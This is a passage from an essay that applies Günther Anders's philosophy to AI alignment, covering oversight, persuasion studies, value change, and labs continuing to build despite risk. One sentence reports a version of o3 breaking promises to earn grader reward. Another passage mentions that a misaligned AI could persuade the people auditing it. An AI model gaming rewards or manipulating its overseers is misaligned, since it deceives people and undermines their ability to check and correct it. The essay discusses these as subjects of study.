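Alignment researchers can fairly object that they already work on this problem. Research on scalable oversight looks for ways to supervise AI on tasks that people can't check unaided. In a proposal called debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. The hope is that people can recognise a flaw once an opponent points it out, even if they would never have found it themselves. Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a model. For example, they may train a simple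 classifier, called a probe, to detect from the model's internal activity whether it is treating a statement as true or false.

Anders wanted something similar to interpretability research. He wrote that people must learn to read the innards of machines as ancient seers read those of sacrificed animals, and he quoted a saying from his imaginary Molussia, "Torture things until you make them confess". But he wanted to find out what machines would turn people into, whereas interpretability researchers want to know what a model is computing. He also had no method, and answered "I also want to know" when he asked how anyone could learn to read machines this way.

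His defenders can reply that better instruments give an overseer more information without making the overseer grasp what it means. Suppose someone approves 400 actions by an AI agent every day, and a reliable monitor shows that each has a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm. Each approval looks reasonable, yet together they will cause serious harm about once every two and a half days. The overseer has the information needed to work this out but may still fail to grasp it.

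An employer can solve this problem by adding up the risks and stopping the agent when the total reaches a limit, without expanding anyone's imagination. Institutions often protect people from their own weak judgement this way. Someone still has to care enough to set the limit and keep to it when that becomes expensive, which is a matter of motives rather than oversight.

### Do products change the values AI should serve?

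Alignment needs a target, such as what users want or what would be good for them. But Anders thinks that products change people's wants and even their morals. In his metaphor, machines now "coin" people, as a mint stamps coins, rather than the other way around.

His best example is the care people take of their belongings. In a 1958 essay, he says that every earlier morality treated such care as a virtue, but that carelessness has become the virtue because mass production depends on people throwing things away. He heard of a student in the 1940s who had to undergo psychoanalysis because he kept refusing to let his mother buy him new clothes he didn't need. Anders adds in a note that cars make their drivers more ruthlessly competitive than bus passengers, and that nothing has done the workers' movement such lasting harm. His only evidence for this is what he thinks anyone with a little imagination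 can see.

If Anders is right, AI could satisfy people every year and still lead them to an outcome they would have rejected at the start. An assistant might begin by drafting a user's difficult letters. After a few years, the user might prefer not to deal with difficult people at all, and the assistant would arrange that too. Because the user would be satisfied throughout, satisfaction surveys would not reveal a problem.

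Two experiments from 2026 measured how much AI can change people's views. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers then compared the ratings with those of people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

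The elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics themselves and were paid for about eight hours of research. After losing to the AI, 43 of them came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against it and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement they achieved | AI's lead over them |
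|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI seems to have won by supplying more information. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned AI could also persuade the people who audit it. Auditors could protect themselves to some extent by making it write short messages slowly, but they would still face a persuader as good as a coached champion.

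In the other experiment, a chatbot spent eight weeks covertly arguing against its users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found that this changed opinions by 0.034 standard deviations in their main comparison of 2,566 people. That would move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 51st. A single open conversation had about ten times the effect, which would move the same person to about the 63rd.

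The covert effect was so small that the researchers could barely distinguish it from zero, and they found no clear sign that it grew over the eight weeks. This is some evidence against the fear that influence builds up unnoticed. However, the average includes people who may hardly have mentioned basic income to the chatbot, and eight weeks is short compared with the decades over which cars and television affected people.

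Neither result is much evidence about people's values. Someone can come to support a basic income after learning a new fact about its cost, while still caring about the same things as before. The researchers in both experiments also told the AI to persuade people, whereas Anders thought that using a device changes people whatever its makers intend and whatever content it delivers. To test that, researchers would have to spend several years comparing people who rely on AI assistants with similar people who don't, and ask them about things like patience or loyalty rather than policy.

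Alignment researchers have considered the problem. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell warned that an algorithm rewarded for clicks may learn to change its users' preferences so that their clicks become easier to predict. The hard part is deciding whether a system should then serve the preferences people had before it changed them, those they have now, or those they would endorse after thinking it over. Each choice has drawbacks. A system that served only the earlier preferences, for example, would ignore changes of mind that people had made for good reasons.

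Anders gives little help here. He held that the human essence "consists in not having an essence", and that earlier machines had already shaped the people whom new machines shape. On his view, then, people have no natural values for AI to corrupt. He can still object to how their values are changed. A better test than naturalness would be whether people would accept the change once they knew its cause. The student's mother might have stopped buying clothes if she had understood whose interests her idea of a well-adjusted son served.

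### Elke Schwarz on moral atrophy

Elke Schwarz, who writes on the ethics of digital technology and autonomous weapons, has done most to bring Anders into the discussion of AI. In *Günther Anders in Silicon Valley* (2019), she objects to describing AI as either an "incredible miracle" or an "incredible horror". Both descriptions present it as something that will happen to humanity, and so distract from the responsibility of those who produce it. She recommends that people exercise their moral imagination so that their capacity for responsibility "does not atrophy".

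In Anders's account of the Promethean gap, people's ability to imagine and feel stays roughly the same while their deeds outgrow it. Schwarz suggests that the ability itself may atrophy, because people use it less as they hand over more decisions. Her claim is more worrying in one respect, since it would apply even to small decisions that anyone can easily imagine. It is also easier to test, because researchers could give one group of officials an AI's recommendation in every case for six months, let another group decide alone, and then compare how well each handled new cases without help.

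Schwarz develops the idea in a more recent essay for Political Theology, writing that we "align ourselves" with the logic and capacities of the technologies we create. This reverses the usual meaning of alignment, which is fitting AI to human values. People get used to judging everything by speed, scale and efficiency, at which AI does best. Both kinds of alignment could happen together, and a system would then be easier to align partly because its users had come to expect less of it. Schwarz denies that any of this is inevitable, and points out that Anders never excused people, including himself, for going along with it.

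Schwarz lists many tasks that people now give to AI, from summarising texts to therapy and writing laws, but this doesn't show that anyone's moral ability has declined. Delegation can even improve it. For example, a doctor who spends less time on paperwork has more time to think about a difficult patient. Schwarz's case is strongest where the machine takes over the moral judgement and the person only approves the result.

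### People who know the danger and go on building

Under Anders's technical imperative, industry must make whatever it can, and people must then use what it makes. Feasibility replaces moral decision, so failing to make a possible product seems scandalous.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, came close to admitting that scientists follow the first rule. He told a security hearing in 1954 that when they see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded.

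The second rule has obvious exceptions, and Anders deals with them rather too easily. He says that poison gas doesn't count because it was unusable in 1918, when it endangered the troops who released it. Countries have stored hydrogen bombs for decades without dropping one in war, but he counts a threat to use a weapon as a use of it, a definition so broad that almost every weapon would count as used.

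Human cloning is a better test of the first rule, because Anders himself predicted it. Scientists in China cloned monkeys in 2018, so a human clone is probably feasible, but no case has been confirmed. Many countries ban human cloning. Also in 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited as embryos, and a court later sent him to prison. So the temptation to make what can be made is real, but societies can resist it. Cloning is probably easier to resist because a clone would give no company or army much advantage over its rivals.

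Superhuman AI would give the companies that build it an enormous advantage. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people who knew about the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI in November 2026. Both companies had models far more powerful than any they had released, and many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted to stop training new models entirely. Several said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and employees feared executives would put profit first.

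The people in charge have also spoken about the danger. In September, Anthropic's alignment lead wrote in a post quoting an essay by the company's chief executive that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits.

Anders says that people build what they cannot imagine, but he never thought that ignorance was the problem. His claim can therefore apply even to AI developers, who have described the possible catastrophe in detail. In *Commandments in the Atomic Age*, written in 1957, he says that people carry on "as if we were not aware" of what they know perfectly well. He thought his contemporaries lived in an age of inability to fear, and that they felt less inner resistance to their deeds as the deeds grew larger. A person who might never drive again after running over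 a child can discuss human extinction over lunch and then go back to work.

Competition offers a simpler explanation. Suppose the leaders of a company believe that the chance of human extinction is 10% if every company continues, and 8% if only theirs stops. By stopping, they would give up everything the company has and leave most of the danger in place. It isn't surprising if even leaders who can fully imagine the danger continue.

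But in a population of eight billion, those two percentage points amount to 160 million expected deaths, and a leader who gave these deaths anything like their full weight would stop. The explanation from competition therefore assumes that people weigh their company's survival far more heavily than strangers' lives. On Anders's account, they might do so because they can feel the loss of a company but not the loss of 160 million people.

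The leaders may instead believe that if they stopped, less careful rivals would take the lead and raise the risk to 11%. The same concern for human life would then be a reason to continue. Whether the true figure is 8% or 11% is a factual question that stronger feelings can't answer, but they might make people examine the answer more carefully, since 11% is a convenient figure for anyone who wants to keep building.

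We can test the two explanations by looking at what people do when their rival disappears. Scientists joined the atomic bomb project largely because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. When it was becoming clear in late 1944 that Germany would not, the physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned, but almost everyone else stayed. This favours Anders's explanation, although the war with Japan continued and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union.

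The Axios report suggests the opposite. If human nature were the problem, one would expect employees and executives to be about equally unmoved, but Mills's sources were frightened and thought their executives were not frightened enough. Both groups have the same human faculties but different jobs and different things to gain or lose, so incentives explain the difference better. Anders could answer that the employees' fear is still far too small, since many of them keep working at these companies. But he gives no way to measure how much fear would be enough, just as he gave none for remorse.

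The companies also say they don't always follow the technical imperative. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Withholding a model from release would be only a partial exception, since the company could still use it internally.

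Anders also blames the lack of fear partly on the division of labour. In his account, people believe that every problem belongs to some group of specialists, so someone who isn't allowed to meddle with it soon feels no need to worry about it. Fear is then "dealt with" in another department. A safety team may have this effect on the rest of an AI company by reassuring engineers that someone else is taking care of the danger. Mills's report contains no evidence that this has happened, and a company without a safety team would surely be worse. But alignment research could make people less careful in this way even when the research itself is good.

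### Exercises, judgements and pauses

In *Commandments in the Atomic Age*, Anders tells readers that their first thought on waking should be "Atom". They should then force their imagination and feelings to widen until they can take in what humanity is doing. He says they need the courage to be afraid, and must not let politicians or generals tell them that the subject is none of their business. Elsewhere, according to Political Theology, he called for new "spiritual exercises", modelled on those of Ignatius of Loyola, the sixteenth-century founder of the Jesuits.

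The other half of Anders's remedy concerns products. Schraube (2005), in *Anders, Günther*, explains that Anders looks for morality mainly in things and only secondarily in people's hearts, because products embody ways of acting. An official in charge of nuclear weapons could find nothing very wicked in his conscience, even though the weapons embody the principle of killing everyone in a city. Anders therefore adapts Kant's rule about acting only on maxims that could become a general law. In his version, people should have only things whose built-in maxims they could adopt as their own.

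He wants people to apply this test before anyone makes the product, and complains that nobody consults the public about making bombs any more than about making toothpaste. The test works well for a product with one purpose, but less well for a general AI model, which can teach a child to read or help a swindler write letters. Developers may also not know a model's maxim until they have trained it. The version of o3 that broke promises when it predicted that the grader would reward results had a maxim of sorts, "do whatever earns the reward", and it would fail Anders's test. But researchers had to train the model and then run an experiment to find that out. For AI, people would have to apply his test after training and before release, when companies already test their models.

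Technical alignment, if it worked, would make a model safe regardless of how its developers felt about it. This is a great advantage over moral imagination, because it doesn't require anyone to become a better person first. But alignment protects people only if companies wait for it, and the employees who spoke to Mills worried that companies wouldn't.

Regulation and pauses restrain developers more directly than Anders's moral exercises do. Suppose 20 developers could each build a dangerous system, and the exercises make each one, independently, 95% likely to refrain. The chance that all 20 refrain is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A law with inspections and penalties can stop developers whom the exercises fail to persuade. If the law also binds their rivals, it removes the excuse that a rival will go ahead anyway.

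Laws need supporters, however, and moral imagination may do more good among voters and legislators than among engineers. Grelz argues that Anders's ethical imperative anticipated Karl Jaspers's and Hans Jonas's idea of global responsibility, and possibly influenced both. Jonas later argued that when the stakes are high enough, people should give bad forecasts more weight than good ones, which is close to the precautionary principle in environmental law. If Anders did influence Jonas, his thinking may have reached policy indirectly.

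Anders also saw why a ban can never be final: people would still know how to build a bomb after dismantling every one. He thought they would have to decide every day not to build another. The Brooklyn Rail's *Welcome to the Anderscene* (2024) describes the result as infinite delay. A pause in AI would have the same weakness, because the methods would survive it and computers might become cheaper in the meantime. But training a frontier model takes a large data centre, which is much easier to find than knowledge of the methods.

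Nobody seems to have recorded a test of Anders's exercises. He didn't say how long people should practise, or how they would know that their imagination had grown. In *Torturing Things Until They Confess*, Schraube asks who is supposed to develop this imagination. In *The Obsolescence of Enlightenment?*, Filk (2026) uses Anders to argue that media education fails against extremist campaigns on social media when it relies on rational enlightenment. That supports Anders's view that information isn't enough, but doesn't show that exercises would do better.

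Some indirect evidence comes from *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), in which Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic found that people gave more money to help one named child than to help millions described in statistics, much as Anders would have expected. People who were told about this tendency gave less to the named child and no more to the millions.

Vivid pictures may work better than warnings about psychology. In 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. In surveys, viewers' opinions on arms policy changed little. But President Ronald Reagan, who saw the film before the broadcast, wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". Four years later he signed a treaty that abolished a class of nuclear missiles. Much else had changed by then, including the Soviet leadership, so the film may have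 made no difference.

The most recent evidence would have irritated Anders. In their last experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues asked professional fundraisers and an AI to persuade people to donate real money to Save the Children. The AI was more than three times as effective. It got people to act on behalf of children they would never meet, which is part of what Anders wanted from moral imagination. The experiment doesn't show whether the donors felt any more for the children. An AI with this ability could presumably also raise money for worse causes.
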